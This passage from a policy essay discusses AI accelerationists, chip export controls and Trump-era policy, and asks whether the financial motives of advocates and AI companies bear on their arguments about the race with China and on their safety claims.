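Accelerationists object to some of these more than others. Leicht writes that the camp's political operatives joined in "the Pentagon's war against Anthropic", which suggests that they saw it as an attack on a rival faction rather than on AI. By their own principles they should have been alarmed, because a government that can punish one developer for its policies can punish any of them, and investors will worry about which company is next. Tighter chip rules divide the camps more predictably. A techno-optimist would see them as a brake because they reduce Nvidia's sales, while someone who wants to keep China behind would see them as progress.

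Trump can therefore be an accelerationist about regulation and still slow AI down through his policies on immigration, trade and defense. It is unclear how much he has slowed it, because American companies kept building data centers and releasing stronger models.

### Do the motives matter?

Critics accuse both camps of defending their investments. Hyams, a board member of an opposing super PAC, calls the China argument "a self-serving con" and says the loudest voices for acceleration have direct financial ties to it. He also thinks the accelerationists adopted the argument recently because voters dislike being told that delay is murder, but Andreessen used it in 2023 and his firm's website used it in 2024. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer about an open secret in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". OpenAI's comments on the *AI Action Plan* mentioned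 China more than 30 times, including in its request for looser copyright rules on training data.

Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund soon after he published *Situational Awareness*, and Transformer reports that it invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. He could have made those investments because he sincerely believed the essay, or he could have written the essay to promote the fund, as a cynic would say. We can't tell which from his finances, and his financial interest has no bearing on whether he is right that superintelligence would win a war.

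Motives matter more when the public cannot check a claim. Anyone can check whether Chinese companies keep buying American chips, so Nvidia's financial interest in the answer matters little. But if Anthropic reports that its newest unreleased model is too dangerous to release, or OpenAI reports that its own is safe, outsiders cannot check what the model did in private tests. Each company's interests are then a good reason to want an independent evaluator with access to the model.

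Accusations about motives can also weaken the accuser's own case. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for rules that could bankrupt them, and took this as a sign of a hoax, though most people would take it as a sign of sincerity. Sacks attributed the companies' position to self-interest, saying they want to slow down because they face enormous liability if their products enable a truly damaging cyberattack. But they face that liability only if their products could enable one, so his explanation assumes much of the danger that Trump denies.

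A better test is whether people keep to an argument when it hurts their interests. Meta, Amazon and Microsoft have invoked the race with China to oppose rules that would bind them. Meta funded advertisements saying that America must not lose to China, yet a trade association that represents all three companies lobbied against stronger controls on the chips China needs, which were meant to slow their rivals. Anthropic's support for chip controls does not pass the test either, because Anthropic loses nothing when Nvidia cannot sell to China. Holding back a finished model while OpenAI released one would test Anthropic, because it would lose a great deal by doing so.
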